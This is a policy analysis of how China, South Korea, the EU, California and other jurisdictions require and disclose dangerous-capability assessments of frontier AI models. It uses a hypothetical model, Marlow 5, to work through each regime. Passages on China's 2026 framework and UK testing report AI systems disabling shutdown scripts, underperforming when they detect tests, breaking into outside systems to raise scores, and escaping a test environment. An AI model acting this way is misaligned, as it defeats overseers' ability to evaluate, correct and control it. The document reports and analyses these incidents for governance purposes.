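- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or harm to their health
- two failures of accuracy and reliability, which matter mainly in services such as medicine and finance.

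The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes.

The provider also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. The second bank prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The provider must update all three banks at least once a month.

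Suppose Marlow wants to offer Marlow 5 to the Chinese public through a local company. It uses the smallest samples the standard allows:

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without any of the 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | 921 (92.1%) |
| The same, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 915 (91.5%) | 908 (90.8%) |
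| Refuses questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 291 (97%) | 287 (95.7%) |
| Refuses questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 21 (7%) | 12 (4%) |

A provider has to meet all four thresholds, and Marlow 5 fails the first time because it refuses too many harmless questions. Marlow then trains it to be less cautious. The other scores get slightly worse, but the model passes.

Marlow also has to check its training data. People must examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. Software must check at least a tenth of the data and find at least 98 percent of that sample acceptable. Marlow can't use any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Marlow has to assess the service again after an important update to the model.

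The 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw output, which makes the test more demanding because Marlow can't reach the mark by adding a filter to a bad model. But a model with a true rate of 89 percent would pass a single check of 1,000 answers about one time in six. Marlow also writes the questions itself, and the method doesn't appear to stop it from drawing a new sample after a bad result. The regulator's own tests are therefore the main protection against a provider that wants an easy pass.

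### Content and capability

Marlow 5 could pass all of this and still give novices a 25-point uplift on pathogens. None of the 31 categories specifically covers biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. A question about growing a pathogen might belong under terrorism, national security or harm to health, but a provider could fill those categories with other questions.

A provider that included such questions could still pass if its model failed all of them, because the pass marks are averages. If a category has 50 of the 2,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and a model that gave a dangerous answer to every one would lose 2.5 percentage points. This also applies to the refusal test. If a category has 20 of the 500 questions, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them, and a model that answered all 12 but refused everything else would score 96 percent.

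The bigger difference from a dangerous capability assessment is how the tests treat refusals. Testers in the novice trial use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, but the Chinese standard counts refusing a dangerous question as a pass. That is a sensible way to test a chatbot that runs on the provider's own servers, but much less useful for a model that anyone can download, since users can train the refusals away. The standard's security checks look for backdoors and attacks on the service, but they don't measure whether the model could help someone attack other systems either.

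The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that related Chinese standards present the Communist Party's information controls as AI safety. This argument is fair for the first group of risks, which includes criticism that officials consider subversive alongside terrorism. It applies less to the rules on privacy and discrimination, which would be unremarkable in many democracies.

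### What newer Chinese documents cover

Chinese authorities have written extensively about weapons, hacking and loss of control, but mostly in non-binding documents. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the second version, released a year later, as a significant evolution in the risks covered, including the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second version also introduced a way to grade risks, which regulators could adapt to their own sectors.

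TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee that also produced GB/T 45654, published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. The framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The break-ins closely resemble the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. TC260 points out that such behavior makes safety evaluations less reliable. This is also a problem for China's registration tests, because a model that recognized the test questions could behave better for the regulator than for the public.

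The framework separates hacking attacks that people order from those that an AI agent starts on its own. People with little skill can now direct complex attacks in ordinary language. An agent with a legitimate task may break the rules and attack another system because that helps it finish. The framework also warns that AI might improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview that the framework is guidance rather than mandatory law, but that regulators can judge companies against it (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That could put quite strong pressure on companies in China, where a provider needs the same regulator's cooperation to register its next service. Still, a regulator would find it hard to fine a company just for skipping a test that the framework recommends.

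In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. An instruction to get better is hard to enforce without a way to test whether a developer has improved.

Some of those tests now exist. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a state-backed institution has extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, and TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety. Another issue of the newsletter reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term, a judgment that looks weaker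 after the summer of 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities were building a benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

China could make these tests part of registration. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards for agents, six of them for the next one or two years, including security testing. China wouldn't necessarily need a new law to enforce a hacking test for public chatbots, because it could add the test to the standard that providers already use and refuse to register services that fail.

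### A release that the rules didn't decide

GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows how much the present system leaves to companies. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that its hacking abilities were close to those of American models. The model had found flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk and acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model after release.

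This was a decision about a dangerous capability, and no Chinese rule is publicly known to have required it. The Interim Measures regulate services, and offering a file for download probably isn't a service. A developer could therefore go through months of checks before offering a model as a chatbot, but face no equivalent test before publishing the weights, which is more dangerous.

Z.ai justified publishing its model by arguing that defenders need powerful open models too. Hugging Face had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agent, after American models refused to help. But the argument is much stronger for a model whose developer has tested what attackers could do with it. The Shanghai AI Lab and the consultancy Concordia have written a framework for such tests. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes it as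 requiring developers to test for extreme risks before release, but the framework is voluntary and no regulator enforces it.

China may eventually put more of this into law. According to AI Safety in China, the new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no binding duties for developers. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, promised faster work on AI legislation and on safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), but would get transition periods and regulatory sandboxes to reduce the burden. China still has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the next day.

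### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has a national law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect with its enforcement decree on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act has three separate tracks, as IAPP explains. One sets transparency duties for generative AI, and another sets duties for high-impact AI that depend on its use in sensitive fields. Only the third, for what summaries of the Act call high-performance AI, is mainly about the most capable models. If a system is both high-impact and high-performance, its operator must follow both sets of rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

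South Korea counts an AI system as high-performance only if its training used at least 10^26 operations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Marlow 5, at 1.92 × 10^26, exceeds that threshold. The rules also consider how advanced the technology is and whether the system could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Officials have explained these as further conditions that a system must meet. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* instead interpreted the drafts as also covering systems that the government designates on other grounds. Under the officials' reading, capable models below the threshold, such as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, would not be covered. Under Baker Botts' reading, the government might be able to designate them.

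If Marlow 5 qualified, Marlow would have to identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life cycle. It would also have to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't list specific dangers, such as pathogens or hacking, that an operator must test for, and it doesn't ban the release of a model that does badly on tests. Its incident duty is also looser than California's, because it doesn't set a deadline for reporting each incident.

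According to Baker Botts, ministry notices under the Act specify what operators must document and when they must file it, and non-binding guidelines provide examples and checklists. Large foreign developers must appoint a representative in South Korea, who can submit the safety results for them. The ministry expected this requirement to apply to companies such as OpenAI and Google, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

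### Light penalties and no known model

South Korea's duties are in force, but the government has promised not to enforce them yet. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that there will be no investigations or administrative sanctions during a grace period of at least a year, which the government may extend. A support desk helps companies work out whether the law covers them. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. Marlow would therefore be breaking the law if it ignored them in 2026, though it would be unlikely to face sanctions.

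Marlow might not suffer much afterwards either. The ministry would normally first order it to correct a failure to assess its model, and could fine it only if it ignored the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, and there are no criminal penalties. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is roughly five minutes' revenue, while the EU could fine the same company eleven days' revenue. A Korean order could still matter to a developer that wants government contracts or cares about its reputation, but a company that expected a proper assessment to cost millions would save money by paying the fine.

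It's also unclear whether the safety duties apply to anyone. When the Act took effect, officials said no model in South Korea or abroad met all the criteria, and the ministry doesn't appear to have named one since. The officials' claim is surprising because the research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Either the ministry didn't accept such estimates or it thought the other conditions ruled the model out. Outside estimates can be wrong, as Anthropic's disclosure about its own models showed. But models have become much more capable since January 2026, and if none qualifies, the criteria are probably too narrow to be useful.

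South Korea has sensible reasons to start leniently. Companies had little time to prepare, because the decree took effect only about ten weeks after the ministry published its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* for comment in November 2025. The country also wants its own frontier models, and heavy fines could discourage local companies from building them. But neither is a reason not to publish a list of the models the ministry has considered, which would show whether the threshold works without burdening developers.

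### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote research and use. The law calls on companies to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance. It has no fines and doesn't require anyone to test a model. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body founded in 2024, publishes voluntary guides to evaluation and red-teaming. Marlow could release Marlow 5 there with no novice trial without breaking any rule on AI testing, although ordinary laws on negligence and dangerous products would still apply.

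The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute either, but its government does much more testing. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs its own researchers and tests models for dangers such as hacking, biological misuse and loss of control. It gets access to unreleased models by agreement with developers. Leading companies agreed at a summit in November 2023 to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most hadn't yet given the institute pre-release access. OpenAI and Anthropic later gave it that access.

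The institute needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed the institute's test environment, The Straits Times reports. China's registration standard doesn't include a test for this. But the institute can't order Moonshot or any other developer to fix what it finds, and a company that keeps its model closed can refuse pre-release testing. The British government promised in July 2024 to set binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it hasn't yet passed such a law.

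### Binding laws that depend on use

Vietnam's AI law passed in December 2025 and took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, largely by the harm they could do in use. Providers must show that their high-risk systems meet official requirements, and an outside body must certify some of these systems before anyone uses them. Most systems already in use have a year to comply, while those in health, education and finance have 18 months.

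These duties are stricter than any in Japan, but they are poorly suited to models that could help someone make a pathogen. A hospital's diagnostic tool could need a certificate even if it is built on a weak model, because a wrong diagnosis could kill a patient. Marlow 5 might not count as high-risk because it is a general chatbot, even though it could teach someone to grow a pathogen that could kill many more people. The law's broad references to life, health and national security might let officials classify it as high-risk anyway, but the law doesn't appear to have a compute threshold or capability test that would prompt them to check.

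Kazakhstan also has a binding law, in force since January 2026, which sorts systems by risk and bans some uses, such as covert manipulation. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, which took effect the same month, mostly sets principles and leaves ministries to write the rules. To add a dangerous capability assessment to laws like these, a country would need to regulate the model as well as its uses. The EU did this when it added duties for general-purpose models to its AI Act, which had started with a list of risky applications.

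## What have developers published under these laws, and what may they withhold?

In China and South Korea, developers send their assessments to officials, and the public rarely sees them. California requires large developers to publish theirs, and signatories of the EU Code must sometimes publish summaries. The documents published so far give much more detail about how companies make decisions than about which test results would lead to which decision.

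### Who has published a framework

Anthropic was the first major developer to set out its plans for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. The framework covers hacking, mass-casualty weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. xAI's framework dates from 30 December, according to a citation in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after the law took effect, though its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, may have met the requirement in the meantime.

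The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence available up to 3 June. Seven outside experts judged each company on 37 indicators, four of which concerned safety frameworks. These are the framework grades for the five American companies:

| Developer | Framework | Grade | A change the index recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | B- | Use quantitative thresholds |
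| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | C+ | Stop leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, updated | C | Make clear who can halt a release |
| Meta | Safety framework, updated | C- | Set up audits of the framework |
| xAI | Frontier AI Framework, December 2025 | D | Tie thresholds to binding safeguards |

The Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published a framework. Mistral got an F, and the index recommended that it publish a full framework. Mistral has signed the EU Code, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to send their frameworks to the AI Office but doesn't always require them to publish anything, so the F doesn't show that Mistral broke the Code. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, so a difference as small as that between a C+ and a C means little.

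The grades cover voluntary policies as well as legal documents, and Anthropic and OpenAI each have both. Anthropic uses its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't depend on a compute threshold. Having two documents is sensible because the voluntary one can cover smaller models and go further than the law requires. But SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its legal framework, so a company can reduce its legal risk by making its firmest promises in the voluntary document.

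According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it said SB 53 would ensure that developers couldn't quietly abandon their transparency practices. That is true of the framework the law requires, because a developer must publish and justify any material change to it. The law doesn't require this for a pledge to pause in a voluntary policy, although a materially false statement about how a company manages catastrophic risk would be illegal in either document.

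### OpenAI's framework and the ten subjects

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The table compares it with the ten subjects in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which now contains SB 53's main duties.

| Subject in the law | What OpenAI published | What it leaves out |
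|---|---|---|
| Standards | Names ISO 42001 and NIST's risk management framework | How they affect any particular test |
| Capability thresholds | Three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control | The test scores that mark each tier |
| Safeguards | Promises safeguards proportionate to the risk | Which safeguards each tier requires |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Requires a written justification for accepting the risk | Who makes the final decision |
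| Third parties | Says OpenAI "may" seek outside experts' views | Any evaluator's name, or when OpenAI must use one |
| Updates | Promises a yearly review, with material changes published within 30 days | Which modifications require a new California report |
| Security of model weights | Lists encryption, access logs and approval by several people | How capable an attacker the controls could stop |
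| Incidents | Describes how staff detect, investigate and report them | The internal plan's definitions |
| Internal governance | Gives oversight to board committees and compliance reviewers | What happens if staff ignore the framework |
| Internal use | Covers it "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight | Which cases |

OpenAI has written something on every required subject, which is probably enough, since the law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. Its coverage is weakest on internal use, where it addresses only the evasion of oversight. The law gives that as one example but covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general.

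Under the framework's biological threshold, a model reaches tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year is a good idea because if the browser group in a novice trial could use search engines that answer questions with AI, its scores would rise every year, and the measured uplift would shrink even though the model was no safer. But the framework doesn't define "meaningful", so a reader can't tell whether Marlow 5's 25-point uplift would qualify. OpenAI states that it sets performance levels for its tests in advance, so it has numbers it could publish. It treats them as one input to a "holistic judgment", which is reasonable because any single test can mislead, but unless it publishes the levels, outsiders can't show that it ignored one.

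OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so this promise has legal force. It resembles the release ban that California left out of the law, though OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable.

The document gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the EU Code requires them. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring after release over testing before release. The full framework that goes to the AI Office may contain more.

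### How typical this is

Vague frameworks were common before SB 53. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' documents on 65 criteria shortly before the law took effect. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

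Stelling and colleagues set a hard test, with criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. They also marked companies down for lacking things that SB 53 doesn't require, such as a statement of the maximum risk the company will accept, on which every company scored below 25 percent. A framework could therefore score 18 percent and still be lawful. The companies' own best practices are a better benchmark. A company that copied the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

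Developers' frameworks are hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they differ in how they define risk tiers, how often they require testing, and how much margin they leave below a threshold. Some developers promise to delete a dangerous model's weights, while others promise only to pause.

### Reports on individual models

Major companies have continued to publish system cards, which can include the transparency report California requires. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites cards from April and May 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Readers may not know which cards SB 53 required, because it doesn't make developers label them or publish the training compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to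 train, but Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. If Opus 4.7 also took fewer than 10^26, California did not require its card.

OpenAI says its "Safety and Security Model Report" is what California calls a transparency report. This is confusing because the EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office, while California's report must be public. The system card is presumably the public version.

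Of the eleven items in a large developer's report, only four are about risk assessment and the framework. For Marlow 5, Marlow could probably cover those four in a short paragraph:

> We ran a study with novices under our framework, and the model gave them a moderate advantage over a web browser. An outside firm reviewed the study's design. We added filters before release.

This paragraph gives the public very little, because it omits the number of participants, their scores and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Marlow would risk a penalty for a misleading statement if it called a 25-point uplift "negligible", but "moderate" would be difficult to challenge.

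Products built on the models are often even less well documented. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a study that identified 13 AI agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy, only four of which had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. SB 53's reports are about models, so a company might release a new agent that runs on an existing model without publishing a report. The model card may cover some of the same dangers, but it can't cover tools that the company added later.

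Stanford researchers found a wider decline in openness just before SB 53 took effect. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported that the industry was withholding key information. Some of the decline may be due to stricter scoring, since the index made several indicators harder to satisfy that year.

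The EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* graded 38 of these summaries for transparency, and most received a C. It also counted 20 summaries as missing, though that count is preliminary. The grades suggest that a legal duty to publish doesn't by itself produce useful documents.

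### What California lets developers redact

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer can redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years and describe the "character and justification" of the redaction as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose.

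No official has to check the redactions. When SB 53 was still a bill, Hattingh (2025) observed in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that similar bills in New York, Michigan and Illinois would let the attorney general ask for the unredacted version, but California's SB 53 would not. The enacted text doesn't provide for this either, though the Attorney General could presumably demand the unredacted version during an investigation.

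Hattingh's main concern is that almost any information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't have it. Even the fact that a model has a certain ability might qualify. If rivals could copy a company's clever testing method from a short description, the company might lawfully redact the whole method. It could also redact information that only arguably qualifies, since nobody would check the claim. Hattingh proposes barring developers from using trade secrecy to hide information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. He would also let the attorney general challenge redactions after hearing from the company, as federal rules on hazardous chemicals allow.

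These changes would help only with information a company has written down and then redacted. OpenAI's framework, which has no marked redactions, leaves out the performance levels, and the law doesn't require OpenAI to explain why. Hattingh acknowledges that developers would keep considerable freedom over what they put in the documents. His proposals would make much difference to dangerous capability assessments only if the law also specified what a report must contain, such as the test, the sample size and the score.

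Companies worry instead that they will have to disclose too much. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that they were unsure how to protect their trade secrets. Martinez (2025) points out that developers often have confidentiality agreements with the firms that help evaluate their models, and that the right to redact covers only published documents. If a testing firm gave Marlow a secret set of questions, Marlow might fear having to reveal them to the state. But the law calls for summaries, so Marlow could report the result without the questions.

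### What only officials see

Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and employees' reports of dangers or violations are exempt from California's public records law. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, state officials may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. That provision doesn't mention the summaries of risks from internal use. The state's annual public report will cover only incidents, so the public may never learn how many of these summaries a company has filed.

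The legislature explained that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold a description of an unfixed flaw in a company's monitoring, but not to withhold whether the company filed anything.

In the EU, the AI Office receives much more information than the public does. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential information they obtain. Journalists can request documents under the EU's general access rules, but the Commission can withhold them to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Article 78 doesn't bind developers, so Marlow could publish its whole Model Report.

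The Code requires a public summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as" one is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level. The developer can remove anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and doesn't have to describe what it removed. It can skip the summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

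### Are there good reasons for the secrecy?

Some withholding is clearly justified. If Marlow published the answers its model gave to the novices, it could be giving readers laboratory instructions. If it published prompts that got past its safeguards, other people would use them. Test questions are also worth keeping secret, so that developers can't train their models on them.

However, outsiders can check a lot without any of this. Marlow could report that it tested 200 novices for two days each, used a version of the model that didn't refuse, and found scores of 20 and 45 percent. A biologist could ask whether two days was long enough, and a statistician could ask how uncertain the 25-point difference was. None of those facts would help anyone grow a pathogen. When the possible harm is more than 50 deaths, the chance that competitors might learn something about the model is a weak reason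 to hide a result.

The best argument for confidential filing is that a regulator can see the dangerous details and check the work on the public's behalf. This argument is stronger in the EU, where the AI Office gets a full report with sample outputs and can test the model, than in California, where the state doesn't routinely get the full assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If the state relies on outsiders to report problems, it needs to give them enough information to notice them.

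### Can a state force a developer to disclose?

In late December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish "high-level" summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its property and forces it to speak, so the case could affect safety tests even though it doesn't concern them directly.

xAI's property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property, and publication destroys them. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that courts usually weigh the economic damage, the public purpose, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. It is hard for xAI to show that a high-level summary would reveal anything valuable, since OpenAI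 and Anthropic have already published theirs.

SB 53 is less vulnerable to this claim because it lets developers redact trade secrets. But that exemption could make the law harder to strengthen. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't freely publish pesticide data after promising to keep it secret, but could publish data the company submitted without such a promise. If California removed the trade secret exemption in 2028, developers could argue that they had relied on it when they designed their tests. Hattingh therefore wants a public-interest exception now, before companies come to expect complete protection.

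The free speech claim could also affect other disclosure laws. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, the government can generally make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants courts to limit this rule to advertising that might deceive consumers, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that this would call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and many health, financial and environmental disclosure rules. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports a relaxed standard for laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

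On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). PPC Land reports that he applied intermediate scrutiny to the speech claim, a tougher test than *Zauderer*, and that xAI came closest to succeeding there. The ruling was not a complete defeat for the company. In a passage that MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes, Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing", which is less than the likelihood of success it needed. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

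A developer challenging SB 53 could argue that a judgment about catastrophic risk, unlike a list of data sources, is an opinion. Test scores, however, are facts. The state would also have a stronger public interest than in the training data case, because SB 53 is meant to prevent mass deaths. But if the Ninth Circuit adopts xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer*, California might also have to show why the public needs the summaries when the state could collect them confidentially.

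## When is a legally required assessment good enough?

A developer that publishes every detail of its assessment may still have run a poor test. If it gave the model too little time and no tools, it can truthfully report that the model failed the tasks. Lawmakers have tried three ways to rule out such tests. The EU AI Act relies on an open-ended standard, the "state of the art". China sets a fixed test with pass marks. California lets large developers publish their own methods and holds them to what they published.

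### One model, two answers

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, contains a pair of results that shows how much the quality of a test can matter. The institute describes a model's hacking ability by its time horizon. A horizon of one hour means the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. One recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes when it could use 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 4 hours when it could use 50 million. (These are the tokens the model reads and writes as it works, so a larger budget lets it try more approaches and fix more mistakes.)

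Suppose this model is Marlow 5, and Marlow's framework requires extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above two hours. Marlow could release the model without those safeguards after the small test, but not after the large one.

The large test isn't especially expensive. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used 71 of the institute's hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. At $10 an attempt, the same test would cost Marlow roughly:

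71 × 5 × $10 = $3,550

The small test would almost certainly be inadequate under the EU Code, because signatories must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the attackers in their own risk scenarios could, and a criminal gang could afford $10 an attempt too. If Marlow hadn't signed, the Commission could rely only on the words "state of the art". It would still have a good case, because the institute and the security company Irregular had published evidence in March 2026 that tests with small budgets underestimate models' hacking ability.

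In California, running only the small test is lawful if Marlow's framework specifies 2.5 million tokens, but a violation if it specifies 50 million. Marlow would also risk a penalty if it had seen the four-hour result and told the public that the model couldn't manage tasks longer than an hour. But California exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances. A company that never tried the larger budget would therefore have a better defence than one that tried it and kept quiet about the result, which discourages thorough testing.

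Neither test would affect registration in China, because the national standard doesn't measure hacking. If officials had added a hacking test with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, Marlow 5 would have passed it.

### Who decides, and what would prove a breach

| | EU: open norm | China: fixed test | California: developer's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is adequate | The AI Office, then the EU's Court of Justice | The standards committee and the regulator | The developer |
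| Evidence of a breach | Records showing that the developer ignored a better available method | A score below the pass mark, or too few questions | A gap between the framework and what the developer did, or a misleading statement |
| What happens as models improve | The duty becomes stricter without a new law | The test stays the same until officials revise it | The method stays the same until the developer revises it |

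A breach of the open norm is the hardest to prove. The AI Office would have to establish what the forefront of testing was when Marlow ran its test, and then show intent or negligence before it could impose a fine. It could cite public documents such as UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, as well as Marlow's own records. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and be able to justify their methods.

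The Code also requires a signatory to update its Model Report after release if better evaluation methods give it reasonable grounds to think that its case for release no longer holds. A company that had relied on a budget of 2.5 million tokens would probably have had to revisit its case after the institute's results came out. California requires only a yearly review of the framework, with updates "as appropriate", so a company could keep using an old token budget for years.

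### The EU Code's quality criteria

Signatories must run their evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test itself. Developers can show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions weren't in the training data. Marlow 4's 12 successes in 40 attempts would be weak evidence by this measure. To estimate a rate of about 30 percent to within five points either way, Marlow would need roughly:

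1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 323 attempts

External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. Marlow should record how its simulated network differs from a hospital's, for instance if nobody is defending the simulated one. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Marlow could show this by giving the AI Office its test environment, or by having someone independent repeat the work. The Code presents all these methods as examples, so a developer that omits one has not necessarily broken its commitment.

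The rules on elicitation are stricter. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating the model's capabilities, such as giving it more computation, better tools, refined prompts or extra training. At a minimum, they must match what the relevant attackers could do and how customers are likely to use the model. If Marlow expects customers to connect the model to a coding tool, it should test the model with one.

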